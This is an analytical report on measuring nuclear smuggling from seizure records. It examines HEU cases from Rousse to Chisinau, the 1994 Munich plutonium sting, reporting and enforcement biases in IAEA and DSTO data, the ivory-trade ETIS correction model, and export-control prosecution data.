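Five current or former US officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the consensus in the intelligence community was that thieves took a full bomb's worth of HEU from Russia in the 1990s and had been offering samples of it ever since. In all three cases, the people holding the uranium said it was part of a larger stock. The Paris seller mentioned 30 kg. The Chisinau sellers first said they could supply 1 to 9 kg, and a Moldovan investigator later put the planned deliveries at 10 kg.

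These claims are weak evidence because a seller with a few grams has an incentive to promise kilograms. The offers are also inconsistent with one another, and all the powder ever recovered weighs about 9 grams.

Alternatively, someone may have stolen a set of laboratory samples. Patrick Grant, an American scientist who worked on the investigation, and several colleagues noted in a 2014 textbook that the Rousse ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples from particular production runs. Grant said each plant might have dozens of them. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, imagined a thief emptying a room of hundreds of samples into a suitcase. This would explain the uniform packaging, the tiny quantities and the different purification dates. Three hundred ampoules of 4 grams would hold about 1.2 kg, while a significant quantity at this enrichment would fill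 more than 8,000 ampoules.

The dates do not settle the matter, because a bulk thief could also have taken material from several batches. The absence of a large delivery does not settle it either. Police made their arrests at the sample stage, before any bulk stock would normally change hands, so they recovered the samples without learning the size of any such stock.

On the public evidence, stolen samples explain the three seizures at least as well as a bomb-size cache does, though officials may have secret evidence that favours the cache. In either case, one source of genuine HEU probably stayed in criminal hands from the 1990s until 2011, and three sets of arrests did not lead police to it.

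### The judgement that some was never recovered

*Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities and Military Forces* (2004), a report to Congress by the US National Intelligence Council, found it "highly unlikely" that Russian authorities could have recovered all the material reportedly stolen. It also concluded that undetected smuggling had occurred, but did not estimate the amount.

According to the same report, authorities had eventually seized the material in every diversion the council knew about. This perfect record is mostly a result of how cases become known. If authorities usually learn of a theft by seizing the material, nearly every known theft will have ended in a seizure.

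Sukhumi is an exception. An inventory there listed HEU in 1992, but war then cut off access, and Russian inspectors could not find it when they returned in 1997. A senior staff member at the institute said in 2001 that the amount was 655 grams and that it had turned up in Poland, then said a year later that the full loss might have been 2 kg or more. Neither Poland nor Georgia has acknowledged a recovery. The council's statement covered only losses from Russian institutes, so the Sukhumi loss does not contradict it.

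Russian statements gave the National Intelligence Council some grounds for its judgement. In November 2002, Russia's chief nuclear regulator said that material, including grams of weapons-grade uranium, had disappeared from facilities. The atomic energy minister replied that investigators had traced and returned all of it. In March 2005 he said that no thefts of such material had ever occurred. The council pointed out this contradiction in its 2006 report.

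The National Intelligence Council's 2011 report had firmer evidence. It cited the three Georgian seizures as a sign that Russia had failed to recover everything stolen since the Soviet collapse. HEU that probably came from Russia was still for sale in 2010, which is direct evidence that some material remained at large. The seizures do not indicate how much, and estimates of the missing total rely on other methods.

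### Since 2011

None of these lists contains an HEU seizure after Chisinau. The heading of Fedchenko's list gives 2016 as its end date, but the list reprints the table from 2014, so it is weak evidence that no later seizures occurred. Fedchenko and Anthony (2018), in *Nuclear Security in the Black Sea Region*, also name no HEU interception in the region after 2011. The IAEA's count of confirmed cases of unauthorised possession of HEU or plutonium rose from 15 at the end of 2012 to 16 a year later, though no public list shows a case from 2013. A late report or a reclassification could explain the increase.

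At least one case has involved plutonium. A Japanese crime figure offered samples from Myanmar to an undercover agent, and Thai authorities seized them. US prosecutors announced in 2024 that the samples contained detectable amounts of weapons-grade plutonium, and the defendant pleaded guilty in 2025.

The National Intelligence Council had already offered three possible reasons for a fall in seizures in 2004: better security at Russian sites, less smuggling, or smugglers getting better at avoiding detection. Some officials interviewed by Fedchenko and Anthony said publicity about past prosecutions had deterred smugglers. But the same study reports that nuclear security cooperation with Russia broke down after 2014, and that Ukraine lost control of radioactive material and monitoring equipment in Crimea and the east. These changes would make smuggling harder to detect.

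Chance may also explain part of the gap in seizures after 2011. The table has seven seizures from 1999 to 2011, about one every two years. If seizures occurred independently at that rate, the probability of none in the next seven years would be about 2%. But the seven seem to come from three sources: one behind the Georgian cases, one behind Rousse, Paris and Chisinau, and one behind Elektrostal. With three new sources in 13 years, the probability of no new source in the next seven is about 20%. The end of the two long-running series of seizures would be enough to explain most of the gap.

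Analysts had debated an earlier lull, from mid-1995 to 1998, in much the same terms. Optimists credited improved security, while pessimists suspected that more capable smugglers had replaced the amateurs. Potter and Sokova thought the cases that followed gave the pessimists' view some support. The later seizures suggest a simpler explanation for part of that lull. Plants had purified the Rousse, Paris and Chisinau uranium by about the end of 1994, and thieves probably took it during the 1990s, so some of it may well have been in criminal hands throughout the years when police seized nothing.

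## Scams, fake material and police stings in the nuclear record

Many people who offer weapon-usable material for sale do not have any. In 2010 the DSTO listed 50 cases of supposed theft, loss or trafficking of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Zaitseva (2010), in *Nuclear Trafficking*, considered only 26 credible.

Not all of the 26 credible cases were interceptions. Eighteen were seizures, and the rest were four losses, two finds in scrap metal, the theft of about a milligram of plutonium in Germany, and the doubtful Chelyabinsk plot. Counting all 50 alleged cases as seizures would overstate the number of credible seizures by a factor of almost three.

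### Fake and low-grade goods

A buyer without a laboratory can't easily check what a seller is offering, which makes fraud easier. The best-known fake is "red mercury", which sellers have promoted for decades as a secret ingredient of nuclear weapons. There is no good evidence that such a substance exists, and samples have turned out to be ordinary mercury compounds or unrelated materials. A group that buys it gets no closer to a bomb, but the sale can lead to an arrest and a news story.

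Other sellers have real nuclear material, but it couldn't be made into a nuclear weapon without further processing. Of about 500 DSTO cases involving nuclear material, almost 60% concerned low-grade goods such as uranium ore, depleted uranium and thorium, and another 30% concerned uranium enriched to less than 20%.

The IAEA counts scams in Group I of the ITDB, alongside trafficking and malicious use. Someone selling coloured powder as nuclear material and a thief with a kilogram of HEU would each add one incident to the group's total, and the total does not show how many incidents were scams.

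Some cases are partly genuine. The Paris seller of 2001 had a real sample of HEU, but far less than the 30 kg he offered. A database can reasonably include the sample as trafficking, but estimates of material in circulation should exclude the rest of the offer.

### The arrest in Georgia in October 2026

On 7 October 2026, Georgia's State Security Service announced the arrest of a Georgian citizen who, it said, had planned to sell uranium-238 to a foreigner for $700,000. According to Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026), a video of the arrest showed agents using a handheld radiation detector to test two small containers in the boot of a car. One container seemed to hold a light-coloured powder.

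Uranium-238 makes up more than 99% of natural uranium and cannot ordinarily fuel a bomb on its own. Given the price, someone was probably mistaken or lying about what the powder could do, or the seller was hoping to find a very rich, gullible buyer. The security service did not give the quantity.

Even less is known about the buyer, whom the service described only as a citizen of another country. DFWatch's *Man arrested in Georgia accused of trying to sell uranium* (2026) adds that the arrest followed a joint operation by the counterintelligence and special operations departments, which would be consistent with either a sting or surveillance of a real deal. The same-day reports don't establish whether the buyer was an undercover officer, a genuine customer, or someone the suspect still hoped to find.

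In February 2026, Georgia detained two people who allegedly tried to buy $3 million worth of uranium and another radioactive material. This case may be more informative because would-be buyers rarely appear in the record. But Reuters does not identify the sellers, who could also have been police.

### Munich airport, August 1994

The best-documented sting accounts for nearly all the plutonium in the list of seizures. The fullest account of it is the German Bundestag's 1998 inquiry report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses nach Artikel 44 des Grundgesetzes*.

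The deal began in Spain in autumn 1993, when people in business circles, possibly close to organised crime, started discussing a trade in nuclear material. Two paid informants had contacts among them. "Roberto" worked for both Germany's federal criminal police and its foreign intelligence service, the BND. "Rafa", who still formally belonged to Spain's Guardia Civil, began informing for the BND in May 1994, mainly about drugs. Roberto attended meetings of the would-be sellers at a Madrid hotel on 31 May and 9 June. Witnesses said he told the sellers at one of them that the buyers' only testing laboratory was in Munich.

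On 9 July a Colombian, Justiniano Torres, and a Spaniard, Julio Oroz, travelled by train from Moscow to Berlin with a plutonium sample, then went on to Munich. Rafa told the BND that sellers with about 400 grams were in the city. The BND informed the Bavarian police, who sent an undercover officer, "Walter Boeden", to pose as a buyer. A BND employee, "Liesmann", interpreted and played Boeden's partner.

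The sellers gave Boeden their sample at their first meeting with him, on 25 July, and asked for nothing in return. Police could have arrested the sellers then, but the next day police and prosecutors decided to keep negotiating in the hope of seizing more. Boeden refused to pay in advance and satisfied the sellers with a worthless certificate of creditworthiness. Torres flew to Moscow, returned on 6 August without plutonium, and left again two days later.

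On 10 August he landed in Munich on a Lufthansa passenger flight. The suitcase contained 560 grams of mixed uranium and plutonium, including 363.4 grams of plutonium, or about 4.5% of a significant quantity. Police arrested Torres, Oroz and a second Spaniard, Javier Bengoechea. A Munich court convicted the three men in July 1995 and sentenced them to three to five years in prison, according to RFE/RL.

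In April 1995 the magazine Der Spiegel accused the authorities of staging the case to influence the autumn 1994 elections. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that German guidelines forbade police to incite trade in dangerous materials. Parliament opened its inquiry in May.

The governing parties' majority on the Bundestag committee concluded that the charge of staging had failed. Its strongest point was that Torres and Oroz had already brought a real sample into Germany before they met Boeden. They had also offered as much as 11 kg, far more than he requested, and he had avoided a separate offer of lithium. The majority argued that breaking off the talks would have left the men free to look for another buyer.

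The opposition Social Democrats relied on wiretaps and police notes. On 25 July, Torres told the buyers that the rest of the plutonium was in Moscow. The next day, a Bavarian police officer recorded the plan. If the sample was good, Boeden was to show that he wanted to buy, and the suspect was to fetch the material from Moscow. If it was worthless, Boeden was to encourage the sellers, if possible, to look for something better. This second instruction is hard to reconcile with an effort simply to secure plutonium that was already outside official control.

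The majority replied that sellers lie about where they keep their goods, so police had to allow for a stock already hidden in Germany. The trial court accepted that police had to consider both a stock in Germany and a delivery from abroad, but found that by 7 August much pointed to a delivery. Liesmann had told the court that Torres never said exactly where the plutonium was. A Munich court later penalised Liesmann for false testimony on this point.

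The trial court found that the authorities had provoked the crime in the sense that they encouraged men who were already willing to commit it. It called the pressure intense but still permissible. Jungle World's *Illegale Kreisläufe* (1999) reported that by 1999 prosecutors in Augsburg had closed all their investigations into others' involvement in the plutonium import.

It remains unclear who first created the demand. The majority could not rule out that Roberto and Rafa had spread word of interested buyers, and thought one of them had probably helped steer the deal to Munich, perhaps for a reward. It held that the state was not responsible for informants' private schemes. That may be right in law, but it makes little difference to a count of attempts whether the false demand came from an officer or an informant paid by the state.

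It is also unclear whether the 363 grams were already on the black market. According to German press accounts of a letter from Moscow, summarised by RFE/RL, Torres paid $2,000 for two grams in June 1994 and obtained about 400 grams of the same material in early August. The majority cited the June purchase as proof that he acted before the BND had heard of the offer. But Roberto had met the would-be sellers on 31 May, so even the sample may have been a response to demand that an informant helped create. Torres obtained the larger amount only after Boeden had shown interest. A thief may have been holding it for months, or someone may have stolen it to fill the order. The committee ruled out western Europe as the source of the plutonium but could not establish where it was made, stored or stolen.

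On this evidence, the police did not invent the sellers, but they very probably caused the plutonium to travel to Munich.

### Whether stings create the trade they expose

Critics of stings can point out that police are often the only identifiable buyers. Zaitseva found no case in the DSTO with hard evidence linking a state or terrorist group to an actual transfer. Manfred Such, a Green member of the Bundestag committee, argued that the demand for nuclear material came only from journalists, police and intelligence services. The majority answered that there was at least a market of sellers and middlemen, which could be true even if Such was right about the buyers.

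Police stings may do more harm than creating a few artificial cases. The majority itself wrote that nuclear material reached criminals because buyers seemed willing to pay exorbitant prices, and in Munich that buyer was a policeman. News of such offers could persuade a poorly paid plant worker that uranium is worth stealing.

Stings can also make the hidden trade look larger. Days after the Munich arrests, Bavarian authorities told The Christian Science Monitor (*Germany and Russia Spar Over Plutonium*) that they were seizing only a small part of such material. They may have been right, but a sale that police had helped to arrange was poor evidence of how many other sales they had missed.

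The first argument in favour of stings is that few of them fit the critics' description. Zaitseva found that most were reactive, meaning that agents were responding to a tip that someone was already trying to sell. Agents asked plant employees to steal material in only a negligible number of operations. This classification is imperfect because a tip can come from an informant who helped to set up the sale, as perhaps happened in Munich.

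Reactive stings can find real material that other controls miss, such as the HEU seized in Tbilisi in 2006 after border monitors failed to detect it. The seller already had the HEU when the undercover agent found him, and it might still be missing if he had not been offered a buyer.

Some evidence also points to sellers and buyers whom police did not create. In 1996, Bavarian prosecutors seized 2.77 kg of low-quality uranium from a bank deposit box without using an undercover buyer. In 2003, a visitor from St Petersburg asked employees of a chemical plant in Kirovo-Chepetsk, Russia, for 15 kg of uranium. The employees took it and agreed to sell it for about $3,000. Police learned of the deal only because the participants invited a businessman to help negotiate it and he reported them. The visitor's purpose is unknown, and Zaitseva does not give the type of uranium, but the order came from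 an outsider and a sting on sellers would have missed it.

Deterrence is the hardest benefit to measure. If most of the buyers a thief can find are police, trying to sell becomes risky, and some people will presumably decide not to steal. Germany ended its stings soon after Munich, and recorded incidents fell sharply. Critics can take the drop as a sign that stings had been creating cases, but supporters can answer that sellers carried on and police stopped finding them.

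Overall, the evidence for stings against people who already hold material is stronger than the evidence for open-ended offers to buy. The most useful fact about each case for estimating a rate is whether the seller had the material before any officer or informant showed interest, but published accounts often leave this out.

### How the cases change the rate

Undercover purchases led to at least six of the 19 seizures in the table of weapon-usable material: Landshut, the two in Munich, Moscow in 1995, Tbilisi in 2006 and Chisinau. The two Munich entries are the sample and the main delivery from a single deal. Frontline's *Munich* reports that the same undercover buyer had also worked on the Landshut case, so one officer was involved in three of the four German seizures.

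Removing all six would cut the number of seizures by 32% but their total weight by only 11%, from 19.6 to 17.4 kg. It would also leave only about 6 grams of plutonium, because 98% of the plutonium came from the Munich deal. But this would go too far, since some of the sellers plainly had real material before police approached them.

The effect on an interception rate is harder to predict, because scams and police-created sales can be counted among both the attempts and the catches. Suppose sellers make 200 offers in a year. Sixty involve real material that would have gone to a real buyer, and authorities stop 24 of these. Another 120 are scams. The last 20 are sales that would never have happened without a police buyer, and police stop all of them. The table shows the apparent rate if authorities catch 12 of the scams, and if they catch 90.

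| Offers counted | 12 scams caught | 90 scams caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 56 of 200 = 28% | 134 of 200 = 67% |
| Without police-created sales | 36 of 180 = 20% | 114 of 180 = 63% |
| Without scams | 44 of 80 = 55% | 44 of 80 = 55% |
| Without either | 24 of 60 = 40% | 24 of 60 = 40% |

The interception rate for real transfers is 40% in both columns. Removing the cases that weren't real transfers raises the apparent rate from 28% to 40% in one column and lowers it from 67% to 40% in the other. Removing a group of cases raises the rate if authorities caught a smaller share of that group than of the rest, and lowers it if they caught a larger share.

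Sales set up by police nearly always end in an arrest, so removing them should lower the estimated interception rate. Removing scams could raise or lower it, because nobody knows what share of nuclear scams come to light. A con man who approaches strangers is easy to catch, but a customer who has paid for fake plutonium is unlikely to complain to the police.

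## Telling more smuggling from more enforcement in seizure trends

A yearly count of seizures can rise because smugglers make more attempts, because authorities search harder, or because governments report more of what they find. It can fall for the opposite reasons. A trend in seizures is therefore good evidence about smuggling only if enforcement effort and reporting stayed fairly steady.

These causes are hard to separate even within one country. Underwood (2023), in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime*, imagines a country whose reported seizures jump one year and drop the next. More trafficking could explain the jump, but so could extra inspections or a training course on the reporting system. The drop might mean traffickers had switched to unmonitored routes or the trained staff had left.

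In the nuclear record, researchers sometimes know what changed and when. These cases work as rough natural experiments.

### Changes in reporting

The IAEA's yearly totals climbed from 1993 to 2007 and then, according to Nuclear Engineering International, levelled off at an average of about 180 incidents. The peak in the middle of the series came from a change in how one state reported incidents. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute the high figure for 2006 mainly to this change, which they say the state reversed in 2007. According to the IAEA's latest summary, the change raised the totals for both years.

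Neither account names the state, but American figures show how much one country can leave out. By the end of 2005, the United States had reported three incidents to the IAEA, according to Zaitseva (2007) in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*. The DSTO had recorded 180 American thefts and losses since 1991. If a country with a similar backlog starts reporting fully, the world total rises even if the number of actual incidents hasn't changed.

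Late reports caused the rise from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025. The IAEA's database held 4,243 incidents at the end of 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reports 4243 nuclear trafficking incidents since 1993*. The IAEA gave a total of 4,390 a year later, and the total at the end of 2025 was 4,626. The differences are exactly 147 and 236, so the headline figure for a year seems to count incidents added to the database that year, whenever they happened. Eighty-nine old incidents would be enough to explain the whole rise. A chart by date of incident would spread them over earlier years, and 2025 might look ordinary.

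### Changes in enforcement effort

Border detections rose once governments installed radiation monitors. The DSTO recorded 38 from 1991 to 1995, 44 from 1996 to 2000, and 130 from 2001 to 2005.

Turkey offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. From 1993 to 2002 the DSTO recorded 27 seizures there, 25 from police and intelligence work and two from customs checks. In the next three years Turkey recorded 48 incidents, 47 of them at newly equipped checkpoints on the borders with Georgia and Iraq. The total rose from about three a year to 16, but incidents found by means other than customs or checkpoint inspections fell from 2.5 a year to one in three years.

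Most of the earlier seizures involved natural or low-enriched uranium, while nearly all the later incidents involved radioactive sources or contaminated material in scrap metal. The monitors probably detected a flow of contaminated scrap that had existed all along. The rise is not evidence of more uranium smuggling, which may even have declined.

Detections by radiation monitors can far outnumber crimes. In southern Russia in 2010, customs officials treated only 17 of their 7,311 detections as offences. For comparison, the DSTO recorded about 630 incidents in all the Black Sea states over 22 years. Raw detection counts would mostly track the number of working monitors and the volume of scrap and naturally radioactive goods. The number of offences is a better guide to smuggling, although it also depends on the monitors and on what officials choose to pursue.

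Worldwide, the IAEA's totals tripled from about 50 incidents a year in the 1990s to about 150 after 2000. Losses and other non-criminal incidents accounted for most of the increase, while cases of unauthorised possession and related crimes declined from their 1994 peak. A fall in criminal cases is stronger evidence of a real decline when detection is improving, because better detection should have raised the count. It is still not conclusive, because police work exposes most sellers of nuclear material and nobody publishes figures on whether police were looking as hard in 2005 as in 1994.

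Germany's experience shows that recorded incidents can fall when police stop using a particular method of detection. Incidents in the DSTO fell by about half in 1996 and 1997, which Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute to the end of German stings. The timing fits, since Germany banned the stings in 1996, but the ban was probably only part of the cause. The DSTO recorded about 100 incidents worldwide in 1993, so a halving means roughly 50 fewer a year. Germany registered at least 75 from 1991 to 1995, or about 15 a year. Even if all 75 had occurred in the last three of those years, or 25 a year, removing every German case would explain only half the drop.

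Some of the remaining drop could be an indirect effect of ending the stings, because smugglers had been carrying goods through Poland, Austria and the Czech Republic in the hope of finding buyers in the West. Ending the stings also removed some false demand, so enforcement effort and smuggling attempts may have fallen together.

### The lull in serious cases

Seizures of weapon-usable material paused in the same years. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995*, found no confirmed case involving such material in open sources from January 1995 to December 1997, although dozens of cases involving low-grade uranium became known. She gave six possible explanations for the pause, two of them optimistic.

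| Explanation | What would have changed | Evidence available in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Better security at nuclear sites | Fewer thefts | US security programme grew from 9 sites in 1994 to 53 in 1998, and from $11 million a year to $137 million |
| Greater awareness | Fewer thefts, through deterrence | Russia admitted the problem at a 1996 summit, and local papers covered the new security equipment |
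| Governments keeping cases quiet | Lower reporting rate | A Russian criminologist said police knew of several thefts from closed nuclear cities that were never made public |
| More skilled smugglers | Lower interception rate | Insiders at a Kazakh plant stole 146 kg of low-enriched uranium |
| Thieves holding on to earlier hauls | Attempts postponed | Parts of a fuel assembly stolen in Lithuania in 1992 kept turning up until 1997 |
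| Backlash against stings | Less enforcement effort | Some intelligence agents reportedly turned nuclear material away |

Zaitseva later gave more weight to shifting routes. In her account, the more persistent smugglers gave up on central Europe and turned to poorly guarded routes through the Caucasus, Central Asia, Turkey and the Balkans. The only two seizures of weapon-usable material she lists outside Russia from 1996 to 2000, at Rousse and Batumi, were both in this area. They are consistent with her account, though two cases are weak evidence for it.

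Part of the lull was a reporting gap. Later lists include three seizures from June 1995 that were missing from Ewell's open sources, including one of 1.7 kg of HEU in Moscow. The pause therefore began about six months later than it first appeared.

Later evidence also supports the idea that thieves held on to earlier hauls, since some of the uranium seized in Rousse, Paris and Chisinau may well have been in criminal hands throughout the lull. The DSTO's count of uranium thefts from Russian nuclear facilities fell from 29 in the 1990s to four between 2000 and 2012. Together, these findings suggest that new thefts became rarer while some old material stayed in circulation. The record can't rule out undetected thefts by more skilled smugglers, because it contains only failures.

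### How the ivory model corrects for effort and reporting

Researchers on the ivory trade have gone furthest in correcting seizure trends for changes in enforcement. Their data come from the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS), which the wildlife trade organisation TRAFFIC runs for CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. CITES asks its member states to report every ivory seizure. Underwood, Burn and Milliken (2013) built a statistical model of these data in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade*, and later ETIS reports use an adapted version of it.

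For each country and year, the model multiplies the number of illegal transactions by the interception and reporting rates to get the expected number of records, just as for nuclear seizures. It estimates transactions separately for raw and carved ivory in several weight classes. Since nobody can observe the interception and reporting rates, the modellers looked for measurable proxies that should rise and fall with them.

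The main proxy for interception is the law enforcement ratio. Suppose Malaysia seizes a shipment that came from Tanzania and was bound for China. The seizure counts as a catch for Malaysia and a miss for Tanzania, but it doesn't count for China because the shipment never arrived. A country that made 10 seizures and let through 30 shipments that other countries later seized would have a ratio of 10/40, or 0.25. The original model used the previous year's ratio together with a World Bank score for the rule of law.

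Later versions added a measure of each country's position in the trade chain. A country that is the final destination for ivory could score 1 even with very poor customs controls, because no later country could seize the shipments it missed.

Two further proxies stand in for the reporting rate. The first is the share of a country's records that came through automatic reporting or at the request of ETIS staff, rather than by chance from charities or other sources. The second is how reliably the country files its annual CITES reports. The first had the largest effect of the four proxies in the original model.

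The modellers next estimate how strongly each proxy affects the number of records. They assume that illegal trade in each country changes smoothly over time and that each proxy has the same effect in every country. If a country's records jump in the same year as its reporting score, the modellers attribute much of the jump to reporting. They then divide the number of records by the estimated rates to get an adjusted level of trade, with an uncertainty range.

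Correcting for differences in interception and reporting rates can reverse a ranking. Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States, but both rates were much lower in Cameroon. After adjustment, Cameroon had about as many transactions as the United States from 1996 to 1998, and the gap widened in later years as Cameroon moved ahead.

### Why the result is an index

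A simplified example from Underwood shows what the method can recover. Three countries each report 50 seizures. The last column, which is not in Underwood, shows how many shipments there would be if every interception rate were half as high.

| Country | Shipments | Interception rate | Reporting rate | Reported | Index | Shipments at half the interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 20% | 100% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
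| B | 500 | 20% | 50% | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 50 | 400 | 2,000 |

Someone who knows only that B reports half as fully as A, and how C compares with A on both rates, can work out that the traffic is in the ratio 1:2:4. But the original shipments and those in the last column produce identical records and index values, so the data can't determine what share each country catches. The proxies show only which country catches a larger share. As Underwood and colleagues put it, relative rates can be estimated even though their absolute values cannot.

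ETIS therefore sets trade in a base year to 100 and reports changes relative to that year. In the 2013 analysis, the number of illegal transactions roughly tripled from 1998 to 2011. The newest analysis covers 2008 to 2023 and uses 21,395 seizures from 60 countries and territories. According to CITES's *Report on the implementation of Resolution Conf. 10.10 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025), trade in raw ivory in consignments under 100 kg kept falling. Larger consignments levelled off after a decline during the COVID-19 pandemic, and trade in small carved pieces may have risen slightly. The index for total weight also levelled off or rose slightly after a decade of decline.

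Unadjusted figures instead show reported seizures rising by 14% from 2022 to 2023. TRAFFIC's *Briefing Document* (2025) warns against drawing trends from such totals. It describes the same decline and levelling off as CITES, and adds that authorities recorded a 9.9-tonne consignment in 2024, the largest so far.

Ivory researchers can also check the index against evidence that doesn't come from seizures. Rangers record what share of the dead elephants they find were killed illegally. In Africa this share peaked in 2011 and had fallen to an estimated 39% by 2023, which is broadly consistent with the decline in the index. The two need not match closely, because traders may store ivory for years.

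### Where the correction can fail

The proxies require adequate records, but about half the records in the newest analysis lack the trade route information needed to calculate the law enforcement ratio. Uneven reporting from South Sudan caused a problem much like the nuclear peak of 2006. The country reported 246 seizures for 2016 to 2018 and none in the main categories for any other year. The model did not fully correct for this, and the peak in those years shrank when analysts left South Sudan out.

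The law enforcement ratio is also poor at detecting a change that affects every country at once. Suppose 100 shipments pass through two countries that each intercept 20%. The first seizes 20 and the second seizes 16 of the remaining 80, so the first country's ratio is 20 out of 36, or 0.56. If both interception rates fall to 10%, the seizures become 10 and 9, and the ratio is 0.53. Seizures have almost halved but the ratio has barely changed, so the model would probably show a large fall in trade that never happened. This weakness would matter for nuclear smuggling, where many countries installed monitors around the same time.

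Seizures are also a sample of failed shipments. If successful traffickers work quite differently from those who get caught, no adjustment to the seizure data will reveal the difference.

### What a nuclear version would need

There are far too few nuclear cases for this method. The newest ivory analysis has about 22 seizures per country per year, while the IAEA's 359 incidents with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use average 11 a year for the whole world. At that rate, chance alone would produce between about 5 and 18 incidents in most years, so even a 50% rise in smuggling could easily go unnoticed in a single year's figure.

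Seizure records are even scarcer for weapon-usable nuclear material. The original ivory model included only countries that had made, or been on the route of, at least 30 ivory seizures or seizures totaling at least 300 kg. The list of weapon-usable seizures from 1992 to 2011 has 19 entries for the entire world. Adding all 4,626 incidents in the IAEA's database would provide enough data, but the resulting trend would mostly reflect lost gauges and contaminated scrap.

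The proxies would also be hard to build. The law enforcement ratio uses seizures that reveal an undetected crossing at an earlier border, such as the 2006 seizure of HEU in Tbilisi, but only a handful are public. States report to the IAEA voluntarily and confidentially, so outsiders can't score how fully each state reports. Press reports are not a good substitute because editors lose interest in a steady trade and cover mainly unusual cases.

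Direct measures of effort would help more than further proxies. Some studies of other wildlife trades already use them. Underwood cites an analysis of US seizures that considered the number of containers inspected, and one in Ethiopia that used staff numbers, days spent on airport controls and the number of organised operations. For nuclear smuggling, governments would need to publish at least the following for each year:

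- the number of vehicles, containers and travellers screened for radiation, and how many they examined further
- the number of monitors in service, the hours they worked, and how many alarms turned out to be offences
- the number of stings run, including those that found nothing, and whether each began with a tip or with an open offer to buy

National totals, released after a delay, would be enough to study trends without revealing which crossings were poorly covered. The IAEA could also publish incident counts both by when incidents occurred and by when they were reported, which would remove the confusion over years like 2025.

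The figures on stings would be especially useful, because undercover work produced so many of the serious cases. Suppose police ran 40 stings in one year and found real material in 8, and two years later ran 10 and found it in 2. Seizures would have fallen by 75%, but the success rate would still be 20%, which would suggest that seizures fell because police searched less. Even this comparison could mislead, because police run more stings when they receive more tips. If smuggling doubled, and tips, stings and seizures doubled with it, the success rate would stay at 20% despite the increase.

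## Prosecutions and the thin record for chemical and biological goods

There is no public list of seizures for dual-use equipment and chemicals like the one for uranium and plutonium, so researchers rely mostly on court cases and official penalties. A prosecution for illegal export shows that prosecutors believed they could prove someone had sent goods abroad, or tried to, without a required licence or with the help of a false statement. The case file usually lists the goods and the destination, but it may not show whether anyone stopped the shipment, and some cases begin only after the goods have arrived.

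### How cases drop out

Before an offence appears in a public list of convictions, someone must detect it, officials must investigate, prosecutors must bring charges, a court must convict, and a government must publish the result. If half the cases that reach each of these five stages pass it, the list will contain about 3% of offences. If 60% pass each stage, it will contain about 8%, so the list would be two and a half times as long without any change in illegal trade.

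Controlled goods are hard to detect because they often look like uncontrolled ones. Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, gives the example of a steel valve with a corrosion-resistant lining, which is likely to be on export control lists but looks the same from the outside as an ordinary one. Customs product codes, which exist mainly for setting tariffs, match the control lists only loosely, so trade data don't identify the sensitive goods either.

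When officials find a breach, they often deal with it outside the criminal courts. In fiscal year 2006, investigations by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security led to 33 criminal convictions, while the bureau closed 95 administrative cases, which can end in fines or export bans. For Europe, Starks cites a 2022 European Commission report that counted 78 breaches of export controls and seven criminal penalties.

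Prosecutors in some European countries must prove that the exporter broke the rules on purpose, and exporters often say they did not know the rules. Prosecutors may also need a technical expert to convince a judge that an item met the exact specification on a control list. SIPRI's *WMD-related Dual-use Trade Control Offences in the European Union* (2013) describes such cases as hard to win in several countries. Other suspects are outside the prosecuting country's jurisdiction. According to US prosecutors, Karl Lee, a businessman based in China, had supplied Iran's missile programme since the early 2000s. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, uses his case to illustrate how little the United States can do about such suppliers.

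Even successful cases may leave little public trace. A British notice on export violations settled in early 2024 gave the penalties and the regulations involved, but not the companies, goods or destinations. The US State Department, which controls most exports of advanced military equipment, published only 20 cases on its website for 2014 to 2023. The US Department of Justice (2014) warned that its list of major export prosecutions contained only selected cases.

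### What the largest published set contains

Starks built the largest dataset of such cases from 816 documents that the Bureau of Industry and Security released, covering violations from 2007 to 2022. The documents include administrative penalties as well as prison sentences. Starks counted each type of item sent along each route separately, which gave 1,397 illegal transfers, all from the United States. For example, one company's sales of electronics to Russia count as three transfers.

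Of the 1,397 transfers, 850 (61%) involved dual-use goods. This probably overstates the share related to weapons of mass destruction, because dual-use controls also cover items such as encryption. A narrower category, "materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins", has 107 transfers, fewer than seven a year. It is a poor count of chemical and biological cases because it includes materials such as carbon fibre and excludes equipment such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels for making chemicals. The control codes include a digit for the main reason an item is controlled, with one value for chemical and biological weapons. Counting cases by this digit would be more informative, but none of Starks's charts does so.

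The dataset also over-represents transfers that are easier to detect. Only 72 of the 1,397 transfers involved software or technical knowledge, which can cross a border by email. The other 95% involved physical goods. The true proportions are unknown, but officials have far more chances to notice a physical shipment than an electronic transfer.

There seems to be no published count of how many of these goods reached the buyer before prosecutors filed charges. Official summaries often leave this unclear. In its first year, the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a group of US agencies that investigates illegal technology exports, brought 14 cases. A summary in the trade newsletter WTTL describes eight of them as "sending or attempting to send" technology to Russia. Anyone estimating an interception rate would need to know which of the eight were only attempts. WorldECR's *BIS* (2025) reports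 that the strike force brought another 15 cases in 2024, so a few dozen well-described cases could soon be enough for a useful count of arrivals.

### Why convictions do not give an interception rate

Suppose exporters attempt 100 illegal transfers. Authorities seize 10 before delivery, discover 20 more after delivery, and never learn of the other 70. Prosecutors win nearly all the seizure cases because they have the goods as evidence, but they win a smaller share of the cases discovered after delivery.

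| What happened | Attempts | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Seized before delivery | 10 | 9 |
| Discovered after delivery | 20 | 6 |
| Never discovered | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 15 |

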